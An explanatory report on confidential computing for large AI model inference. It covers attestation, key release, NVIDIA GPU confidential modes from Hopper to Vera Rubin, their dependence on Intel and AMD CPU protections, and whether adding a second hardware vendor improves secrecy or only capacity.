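# Vendor diversity in confidential GPU computing for large AI models

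## Confidential computing for large models, and why a second vendor matters

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that let a program run on someone else's computer while its data stays hidden from that computer's owner. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network link, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy it. Confidential computing prevents this by giving the program a region of memory that the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system.

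Cloud companies first offered confidential computing on general-purpose processors. Chip designers have since extended it to accelerators, the chips that do a large AI model's matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA supplies most of the protection available on accelerators, usually alongside a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. A company that protects its model this way therefore depends on the designs of two firms, and a serious flaw in either could expose both the model and its users' conversations. Adding a second vendor seems a natural remedy, though it can add either capacity or secrecy depending on how the company uses it.

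### Who wants protection from whom

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three parties to inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. The model owner has the weights, the numbers that training produced. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, and a thief with a copy can run the model without its owner. The user has prompts and outputs, which may contain medical records or unreleased code. The operator owns the machines and wants to assure the other two that it cannot see the weights, prompts or outputs. When a model owner installs its model in a customer's own data centre, the customer is both user and operator.

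Their wishes conflict because the computation requires readable weights, inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet fast enough for models of this size, according to the paper. So the readable values have to exist on somebody's hardware.

Commercial services usually involve more than three parties. Cohere's *Security Model* for a hosted inference product distinguishes the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model provider and Cohere itself as operator. The product is meant to keep prompts and responses from all four. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* specifies which secrets each party may access. For example, an application developer handles prompts but should never hold the model provider's keys or unencrypted weights.

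Each party treats the others as possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker fully controls the host machine, the network and the storage holding the encrypted weights, so only the inside of the protected environment is out of reach. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definitions they adopt, sets the fairly modest target that reading the data through the platform should no longer be an economically or logically viable attack. An attacker may still find a flaw in the processor's isolation or in the accelerator's firmware, tamper with a component before delivery, or steal a key that signs the hardware's proofs of identity. The operator can also switch the machine off, since confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

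The theft of model weights can do more than commercial harm. The top two of the research organisation RAND's five security levels for model weights, SL4 and SL5, concern models with dangerous capabilities and thieves up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels where it is available, with protection against physical attack and with encryption keys that never leave the protected environment. The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that stealing the weights would then require breaking the same protections that cover users' queries. This makes theft harder, but it also means a single break can expose both the weights and the queries.

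### From the user's check to the answer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or machine whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system, the operator and the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). The hardware also disables debugging tools inside a TEE, since they would let an outsider watch the program run. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a processor's TEE. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* gives Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as examples. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory while the software inside runs as usual.

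Attestation lets a remote party tell a real TEE from an imitation. Without it, shielded memory is of little use to them. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each piece of software it loads. It then signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of software it has approved, and sends a secret only if both checks pass. When the secret is a decryption key, sending it is called key release.

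In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, a request goes roughly as follows.

1. The operator starts a TEE containing a program that can load and run a model. The program holds no secrets of its own, so anyone may inspect it.
2. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys and places the public one in its signed attestation document.
3. The model owner's key server checks the document. If the fingerprints match, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this TEE can open it. The TEE copies the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them inside.
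4. The user's software obtains an attestation document as well, checks it, and encrypts the prompt with the public key it contains.
5. The operator's other programs pass the encrypted prompt along without being able to read it. The TEE decrypts it, runs the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* uses the term mutual attestation for the two checks in steps 3 and 4. A service can carry out one without the other. If the user's software skips its check and the operator decrypts the prompt as it enters the service, the operator can read the prompt even though the weights remain hidden.

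A matching fingerprint proves only that the TEE runs a particular program. Someone still has to read the source code to confirm that the program does not leak data, and then confirm that the running program was built from that source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic favour builds that any party can repeat and compare bit by bit. If the key server belongs to the cloud operator, anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can rewrite the key-release policy and decrypt the weights without compromising the TEE.

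Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a companion post on its own research, describes a more complicated arrangement in a working service. A prompt is readable both on the API server, which turns the text into tokens (the word fragments a model works with), and on the inference server, which runs the model. The weights are readable only on the inference server. Anthropic writes that the decision whether an environment is trusted "ultimately rests on the keyserver". The model owner would therefore admit a second vendor's hardware by configuring the key server to accept its attestations.

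### Why large models need accelerators

Almost all of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which general-purpose processors do slowly. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites Google's first TPU, which ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU. Computing speed has also grown much faster than memory bandwidth, so accelerator designs differ largely in how they keep the multipliers supplied with data.

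Inference has two phases with different hardware bottlenecks. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in one pass. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Every step reads the weights again but does very little arithmetic with them, so memory speed is the limit. Operators recover some of the unused arithmetic capacity by decoding for many users at once.

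The KV cache stores attention data for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Decode still has to read the cache at each step, and in long conversations this can become the main burden. Because the cache is derived from the user's text, it must be kept as secret as the prompt.

Large models do not fit on one chip. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, and Peake lists 288 gigabytes of memory for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, so the weights alone need at least four such chips. A common way to spread them is tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer's matrices. If a layer multiplies an input *x* by a matrix *W*, one chip can hold the left half *W₁* and another the right half *W₂*. The first computes *xW₁* and the second *xW₂*, and the two results side by side equal *xW*. The chips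 must exchange results at every layer for every token, so they need very fast links between them.

Prompts, weights and intermediate results leave the processor and pass through the accelerator's memory, which a confidential virtual machine does not protect by itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect them there. The accelerator can have its own trusted execution environment (TEE), with attestation and encrypted traffic to the host, as NVIDIA's recent GPUs do. If it doesn't, the operator can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE and block everyone else's access to it. They call the second arrangement "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

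Anthropic's post covers the second case because "not all accelerators fully support confidential computing yet". Its design puts a small loader program in a separate virtual machine, and only this loader decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. The hypervisor isolates the loader, and Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds under the threat model above, where the attacker may control the hypervisor. A developer that uses many kinds of chip has to accept a similar guarantee on any chip that lacks a TEE.

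### The chips that serve frontier models in 2026

The leading AI laboratories use many kinds of accelerator. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and lists resilience as one benefit of using several kinds. According to Peake, Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium chips. In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic, which already used its MI355X GPUs, would deploy up to two gigawatts of the newer MI450 series, starting in the first half of 2027.

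Friar (2026) writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that NVIDIA's chips have been "foundational" at OpenAI, whose suppliers now also include AWS, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer. Cerebras hardware serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers at up to 750 tokens a second, according to Er (2026) in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. AMD says its work with OpenAI has run from the MI300X through the MI355X to Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs. OpenAI expects the first Helios systems to come online in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Meta has begun testing its workloads on Helios, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, and plans to first deploy it by the end of 2026. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that TPUs have powered Google's Gemini models for years.

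A laboratory can use a chip without running it in a confidential mode, in which the hardware blocks the operator's access to the workload. Neither Friar's essay nor AMD's announcement of the Anthropic deal mentions confidential computing. NVIDIA offers such a mode on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and names Apple's Private Cloud Compute among the services that will use it. But an operator has to choose a supported configuration and switch the mode on, so a laboratory's purchase of NVIDIA GPUs is not evidence that it uses the mode.

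A laboratory can have four or five suppliers of accelerators but far fewer on whose chips it can hide a model from the operator, as Google's TPUs show. Gemini had run on TPUs for years before Vahdat (2026) announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. AMD, which supplies the host processors, describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the 8tx as the system for "secure and confidential inference", and the other three TPUs of the same generation for training, real-time reasoning and very long prompts.

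### Two meanings of a second vendor

Suppose a model owner has two hardware stacks, A and B. A hardware stack is everything that one deployment's secrecy depends on: the processor's TEE, the accelerator, their firmware and the services that verify attestations. The owner can use the pair in two ways.

The first option is to run the model on either vendor's hardware. Each stack gets a complete copy of the weights, and each request goes to whichever stack has room. This is what AI labs mean by diversified hardware, and it gives them more capacity, more leverage in price negotiations, and continued service when one supplier falls short. But it makes the weights less secure, because a thief needs only one copy and can attack the weaker stack. The weights leak if either stack's security fails.

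Users are somewhat better off under this arrangement, because each prompt goes to a single stack and the user's software can refuse a stack whose attestation it does not accept. If researchers publish a flaw in A, the owner can also have the key server stop releasing keys to A while B keeps running. This protects later prompts, but not weights that someone has already copied. Every key server must stop accepting A. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers can restart a retired, vulnerable TEE and collect keys from any server whose policy still accepts it.

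The second way is to divide the secret across both vendors so that neither stack holds all of it. An attacker must then defeat both A and B to get the whole secret. How much protection this gives depends on how the owner divides it. If A holds the first half of the model's layers and B the second half, an attacker who breaks A still gets half the weights in readable form, along with any user data that passes through those layers.

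Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that anyone holding too few of them learns nothing about it. To share the digit 7, an owner could draw a random digit, say 9, give it to A, and give B the digit 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 and the last digit of 17 is 7. Someone who sees only the 9 or only the 8 still has ten equally likely candidates for the secret. An owner can share every model weight and every number in a prompt this way, using far larger numbers.

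Dividing a request between two vendors adds overhead that running it on either one avoids. Both stacks have to take part in every request and exchange messages, so the slower machine or the link between them tends to limit the speed. The benefit also depends on A and B failing independently, which using two brands of accelerator does not guarantee. AMD processors host Google's TPU 8tx, and they can also host the confidential virtual machine that an NVIDIA GPU connects to. If both deployments rely on the same AMD protection, one flaw in it could expose both A and B.

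## How an NVIDIA GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

An NVIDIA GPU can provide confidential computing only if its driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine. Confidential mode lets only that driver access the GPU's memory. The components involved in this arrangement, and who attests to them, determine whether a second vendor's stack would fail independently of NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA outlines the design in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) but has published few of its details. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University give the fullest outside account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They traced the mechanism on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, by modifying the open parts of the driver and watching what passed between the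 GPU and the host.

### A key in the silicon and a checked start

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU's fuses. Software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key, and further certificates link that certificate to the company's root certificate. Anyone who holds the root certificate can check that a signature came from a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

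The GPU signs attestation reports with a key separate from its fused key, which it derives by combining its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, as Gu and colleagues describe. A GPU that starts with different firmware should therefore have a different attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

When the GPU starts, secure boot allows firmware to run only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature. Measured boot records a hash of the loaded firmware so that a remote party can later check which signed version is running. This record is useful because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. NVIDIA lists rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls such a version, among the attacks that confidential mode should resist. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out returning Hopper servers to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once they have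 reached version 1.8.0.

The GPU contains several small processors, and each one checks or starts the next. Gu and colleagues take the order from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post:

1. On some boards an external security chip starts first. This chip and permanent code inside the GPU both check the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources.
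3. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that handles much of the security work in confidential mode.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory that the host can alter. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU and checks its signature before running it, and that part then loads and checks the rest. A host that tampers with the firmware can stop the GPU from starting, but cannot make it run altered code unless the signature check has a flaw.

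### Closing the GPU to its host

A setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU determines whether the GPU starts in confidential mode. The host, or the controller used to manage the server remotely, writes the setting and then resets the GPU. In a cloud, the operator therefore controls the setting, even though confidential mode is meant to keep the operator out. The user can check the mode in the attestation report (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, *Hopper Confidential Computing*, 2023). Changing the mode requires a reset, and every reset erases the GPU's memory and session keys.

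After the reset, the GPU's firmware sets up a firewall before it opens PCIe, the link between the GPU and the host. Most of the GPU's memory becomes what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. Neither the host nor other GPUs can read this region, and the engines that do the arithmetic cannot read or write anything outside it. The GPU's copy engines can move data out only in encrypted form. A small area of memory stays open to hold the encrypted traffic.

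Data inside the protected region is unencrypted, so the GPU can compute on it at full memory speed. On an H100, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the design relies on that package being hard to open without destroying it. NVIDIA promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe link, but not against sophisticated ones. Its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the package, and the GPU encrypts the traffic to them, according to NVIDIA (2025).

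Confidential mode also blocks some less obvious ways information could leak. The remote-management controller can still read the card's general health but not a tenant's data. The GPU disables its hardware debugging port and the performance counters that programmers use to tune their code, since an attacker could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing. Programmers who need the counters can use a development mode with the same data paths, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

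Gu and colleagues tested the firewall from the host's side by reading the whole 16-megabyte window of addresses through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. They read four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads (7.94 per cent) returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 did, and nearly all the others returned zero.

This is good evidence that the firewall is working, but NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 remaining fields contain or why the host needs them. A zero can mean either that a register is blocked or that the address has no register. The scan also only read the registers and did not try to write to them.

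### The encrypted session

The driver and the GPU next must agree on encryption keys across a link that the host controls. They use SPDM, the standard protocol by which a device proves its identity and sets up an encrypted session. It includes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a public channel. In the textbook version, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, and the GPU picks *b* and sends *gᵇ*, where *g* is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each side can then compute *gᵃᵇ*. An eavesdropper sees *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* but has no practical way to work out *gᵃᵇ*.

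According to Gu and colleagues, the two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret on an H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, two for ordinary programs and two for the operating system's kernel, with a separate key for each direction of transfer.

These keys allow data to move between the two protected memories. The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so all data passes through a bounce buffer, a shared memory area that the host can also read. A prompt reaches the GPU as follows.

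1. The driver software encrypts the prompt inside the confidential virtual machine and writes the result to the bounce buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data across PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and places it in the protected region.

Answers make the same journey in reverse. All this copying and encryption takes time, especially when the GPU receives many small pieces of work.

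The encryption method is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. For each message, it produces encrypted text and a tag, a short value that the receiver recomputes with its own copy of the key. If the host changes one bit, the tags no longer match and the receiver rejects the message. Both sides also include a message counter in the calculation. If the host records message 41 and delivers it again when the receiver expects message 42, the tags don't match and the receiver rejects it. The counter also makes identical prompts look different once encrypted.

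A counter value must never repeat under the same key, so the software has to replace keys before the counter runs out. NVIDIA's August 2025 release did not support this replacement on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Operators using the eight-GPU mode have to restart the confidential virtual machine to get new keys.

Commands need protection as well as data, because a host that could rewrite them might make the GPU run the wrong program or copy the wrong memory. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how one part of the driver, which moves memory pages between the processor and GPU, sends its commands. This part first sends SEC2 a set of signed commands that create 16 pairs of channels, with their control structures inside the GPU's protected region. For each later task, it encrypts a list of commands and places it in shared memory. One channel in a pair copies the list into the protected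 region, decrypts it there and starts it, while the other channel prepares the first for the next task.

### What the two reports contain

Before it releases any secret, a remote party needs evidence about both the GPU and the virtual machine. The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurement records, together with the versions of its driver and firmware. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list what the measurements cover:

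- the fuses that control debugging and the revocation of old firmware
- the firmware stored on the card and the code that the driver loads into its small processors
- the state of the firewall and debugging interfaces after start-up
- the confidential-computing policy in force, such as production or development mode
- software settings that can change while the GPU runs.

None of these measurements identifies the model, the inference program or the operating system. A genuine GPU in the right mode would produce an acceptable report even if the program using the GPU published every prompt. Evidence about that program has to come from the CPU. The CPU's report, signed with an Intel or AMD key, shows that the confidential virtual machine is genuine and identifies the software it started with.

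A remote party also has to know that the two reports come from the same deployment, because separate reports would show only that a sound virtual machine and a sound GPU exist, not that they are connected. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, software inside the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and adds the report's measurements to those of a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records which software a computer has started. AMD's security processor attests to the firmware that contains this virtual TPM. Trust in the GPU's report therefore depends partly on first trusting the software that collected it.

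A user can request a new GPU report at any time. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests, but NVIDIA also recommends attesting regularly in its release notes. Some of the measured settings can change after start-up, and a single early check would miss those changes.

The driver accepts no work until the attestation software sets the GPU's ready flag. Users can also set this flag by hand, so it does not prove that anyone has checked the attestation report.

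### Who checks the GPU

NVIDIA offers a program that checks the GPU's evidence from inside the confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues followed it through these steps:

1. The verifier collects the GPU's certificates but replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
2. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. The service uses OCSP, the standard protocol for such questions.
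3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature.
4. It looks up the driver and firmware versions in the report and downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each. A RIM is a signed file listing the measurements that NVIDIA expects from that version.
5. It compares the GPU's measurements with the expected ones and rejects the GPU if any of them differs.

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does this work on NVIDIA's own servers and returns a signed result. Other companies, including Intel, build on it. Intel's Trust Authority service checks a confidential virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). It verifies the evidence from Intel's processor and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's result and includes the result in the token it issues.

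Intel's sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs shows what a model owner receives. For each GPU, the token lists the chip type, driver version (590.48.01) and firmware version. It also records that debugging is off, that secure boot is on, that the measurements match, and that the GPU's report includes the random number sent with the request, which rules out an old report. A model owner can write a policy based on these entries, for example to release its decryption key only to a GPU with a recent enough driver.

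Intel's service gives customers a second company's check of the processor but not of the GPU, because Intel relays NVIDIA's verdict. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel's service issues no token. A deployment already running could continue, but a new one could not get its keys from a server that requires the token.

Intel also supports a local verifier, which examines the GPU evidence without sending it to NRAS but still relies on NVIDIA for the RIMs and the certificate status. An operator might store copies of the RIMs, but NVIDIA would remain their author. Stored status replies are less useful because they would not show later revocations. Intel's sample token also records that each status reply matches the random number in the verifier's request, so a verifier that enforces this check would reject an old reply.

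The dependence on NVIDIA therefore extends beyond the choice of verifier, because NVIDIA signs the firmware, publishes the measurements that count as correct and decides which certificates remain valid. An attacker who obtained its signing keys for both firmware and RIMs could make altered firmware pass every check above. Verification is also part of the product under the company's licence terms, in which NVIDIA (2026) defines NVIDIA Confidential Computing as its attestation software used with its driver and its CUDA programming tools. Two deployments with different cloud providers and processor brands still share all of these dependencies if both use NVIDIA GPUs.

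### From one GPU to a rack

The mechanism described so far connects one GPU to one confidential virtual machine. The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. These results are computed from users' prompts, so an attacker who can read the data on the links can learn something about the prompts. NVIDIA has addressed this problem differently in each GPU generation.

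In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a scheme for encrypting traffic between Hopper GPUs. One GPU would encrypt its data and send it over NVLink to a bounce buffer in another GPU's unprotected memory, and the second GPU would decrypt the data into its protected region. NVIDIA dropped this encryption for speed in Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU mode it eventually released. This mode gives a single confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches that connect them. Traffic to the CPU still goes through encrypted bounce buffers.

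Protected PCIe partly compensates for this by assigning the switches to the same virtual machine and including them in attestation, as NVIDIA explained when it announced general availability. The host's software should then have no ordinary route to the traffic, but Gu and colleagues point out that someone who can tap the switches or the links could still read or alter it. This guarantee is weaker than the one for PCIe, where NVIDIA promises protection against a probe on the wires.

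NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe only on air-cooled eight-GPU Hopper servers. In its August 2025 release, no confidential mode supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. When a model spans several servers, its data therefore has to take a longer route through the confidential virtual machine.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic with hardware on the links themselves, at close to full link speed. An answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* gives this as the reason for the difference from Hopper. Customers got the feature later than the chip. The August 2025 white paper described groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A forum user later reported eight B200 GPUs working with full NVLink encryption on driver version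 590.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its software for running confidential containers, now lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. It does not list the newer B300, although the company's account of its hardware security gives the B300 the same eight-GPU limit and reports speed tests on it.

The combined memory of the GPUs in a confidential virtual machine determines which models fit inside it. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes, too little for a trillion weights at one byte each. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for those weights and a large KV cache.

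The white paper also describes a Blackwell feature that uses the TDISP standard to access the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. However, according to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell supported only bounce buffers as of driver 590. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the PCIe link in version 6.19, in February 2026, and more of the necessary software is due in later versions.

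NVIDIA's third generation extends the protected area to an entire rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors, and NVIDIA describes them and their connections as one security domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every bus carries encrypted traffic. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA credits the Vera processor's own confidential computing features with making the rack-wide design possible.

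NVIDIA lists the rack as available now, but the status of its confidential mode is less clear. The company's product page names Rubin as a supported platform and refers readers to a separate list for details, though the list for confidential containers includes nothing newer than Blackwell. NVIDIA warns in *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* that support status changes quickly. A buyer would need to confirm the exact combination of processor, GPU, firmware and driver before relying on rack-scale protection.

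| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA Vera |
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or 8 with Protected PCIe | Up to 8 | 72 |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted in hardware | Encrypted |
| Traffic to the processor | Bounce buffers | Bounce buffers; direct access announced | Encrypted |
| Status | Generally available | Single B200 by August 2025; eight with driver 590 | Hardware on sale; not on the confidential-container list |

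A Vera Rubin rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera processor, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's confidential virtual machines would not directly expose it. The deployment then depends on NVIDIA for both the processor and the GPU. Buyers of the smaller HGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight GPUs, can choose either Vera or x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make.

In the 2023 presentation, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud showed confidential and ordinary virtual machines sharing one server, and a single GPU divided among several confidential tenants. The current container software supports neither arrangement. NVIDIA requires every GPU on a container host to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine.

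### What the IBM-led study could check

Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s. Their platform did not support multi-GPU confidential mode, so they gave one GPU to one confidential virtual machine. They could read and modify NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, and from the host they could copy the shared memory to see what an attacker would see. The firmware inside the GPU and most of the CUDA software were closed-source.

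They identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for leaks in each.

| Route | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Driver's calls to the GSP | Read the message headers and queue positions; possibly reorder, repeat or drop calls |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Estimate the size of a large transfer from its duration |
| Reports of memory faults | See when a new fault occurs |
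| Automatic movement of memory pages | Read and alter SEC2's command queue, though SEC2 still checks signatures |
| Erasing GPU memory | Read the erase commands and tamper with the signal that reports completion |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown |

The weaknesses the researchers confirmed concern information about the traffic rather than its contents. In the driver's calls to the GSP, for example, the commands were encrypted, but a table in open memory gave the addresses of the unencrypted headers. For the timing leak, the researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers did not report recovering any weights or prompts through any of the six routes.

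The CUDA route matters most because it carries the model's weights, the user's data and the programs that process them. The researchers intercepted the encryption functions that CUDA calls and identified the keys it uses, which is consistent with NVIDIA's description of the design. They could not follow the data further, and they call the rest of their account of this route "reasoned speculation". They found no leak of user data on this route but did not rule one out.

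It is also unclear from public documents how the chip divides its security work. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles the switch to confidential mode and the attestation report, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, and suspect that NVIDIA moved the functions from one to the other. They also found that SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so its completion signals are unprotected. They could not determine why NVIDIA built it that way.

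The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They tested an H100 with driver versions 550 and 570, but not Protected PCIe, Blackwell's encrypted NVLink or Rubin. They also treat the confidential virtual machine as part of the GPU's trusted computing base. The driver inside it and the GPU share the secret from which all 44 session keys derive, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection without finding a flaw in the GPU.

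## What the GPU's protection inherits from the CPU

An NVIDIA GPU receives data only after a confidential virtual machine has handled it, and the CPU alone protects that virtual machine. This is why Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential mode "cannot operate independently". The memory that the CPU protects contains four things an attacker would want:

- the NVIDIA driver
- the session keys that the driver shares with the GPU
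- users' prompts and the model's answers, in readable form
- usually, the key that decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA describes model owners sending this last key there after attestation, so the weights are readable there too while the model loads.

The CPU report also identifies the software that checks the GPU. Intel's verification service accepts a GPU report without a CPU report, but Intel warns that this is not a complete confidential computing solution. The GPU report does not identify the program using the GPU, so the operator could run that program on an unprotected machine and read everything it handles.

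Even the GPU's session keys depend partly on the CPU. The driver's half of the key exchange starts from a random number generated inside the virtual machine, and a predictable number would let an eavesdropper work out the keys. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors could make them return poor random values while signalling success. The paper describes this as a risk to the keys that protect network connections, but does not show that it broke any. Keys shared with a GPU would face the same risk if the driver's software drew on the faulty source.

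### When only one half fails

An attacker who can read the confidential virtual machine's memory gets the prompts, the answers and the key to the weights, even if the GPU works perfectly. The memory also holds the session keys, which let the attacker decrypt whatever passes through the bounce buffer and send commands that the GPU would accept as the driver's. One such command could copy the GPU's protected memory to the host. The firewall and secure boot would not prevent this, because they are designed to keep out anyone who lacks the keys.

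An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation report does not need to enter the real deployment. They could make a program on their own computer pass as a sound confidential virtual machine, and the model owner's key server would send it the decryption key.

Even if the CPU's protection holds, a flaw in the GPU's firewall or firmware could let the host read the protected region, which contains the decrypted model and the KV cache of every conversation in progress. The confidential virtual machine would still protect anything that never reaches the GPU, such as its network keys or a customer's stored documents. This limits the harm to the customer, but the host could already have copied the model owner's weights.

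If the attacker had instead stolen a GPU's identity keys, an imitation GPU could pass attestation. A genuine driver in a genuine virtual machine would then open an encrypted session with it and send it the weights and prompts.

A failure in either the CPU or the GPU therefore exposes the weights. A CPU failure is worse because it also undermines the check on the GPU. The CPU's report can still be trusted after a GPU failure.

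### Supported processors and what clouds rent out

NVIDIA supports two kinds of CPU TEE for its current confidential virtual machines, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Its list for confidential containers (NVIDIA) and its requirements for the eight-GPU Hopper mode (NVIDIA) name the same four processor generations: AMD's Milan and Genoa, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. For a single Blackwell GPU, the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA) list host software for both companies' processors.

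| GPU | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200, one GPU or eight | Milan, Genoa | Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids |
| Blackwell B200 | Milan, Genoa | Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids |
| Blackwell Ultra B300 | Not on the container list | Not on the container list, but NVIDIA ran its speed tests with TDX |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Milan, Genoa; NVIDIA also documents a server with the EPYC 9555 | Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids |
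| Rubin | Not on the container list | Not on the container list |

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with two EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The host has no NVIDIA driver.

Google offers both pairings. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential G4 machines, which combine RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with AMD's Turin processors. They are available in every region that has the standard G4. The announcement names AMD SEV, a family of features that includes SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's list specifies SEV-SNP, which adds protection against a hypervisor that tampers with the virtual machine's memory, so a customer should confirm which version a G4 machine uses.

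Google also made Hopper GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, its service that lets organisations compute on pooled data without showing it to one another. For Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs and its own Titan security chip. Microsoft's Azure uses AMD processors.

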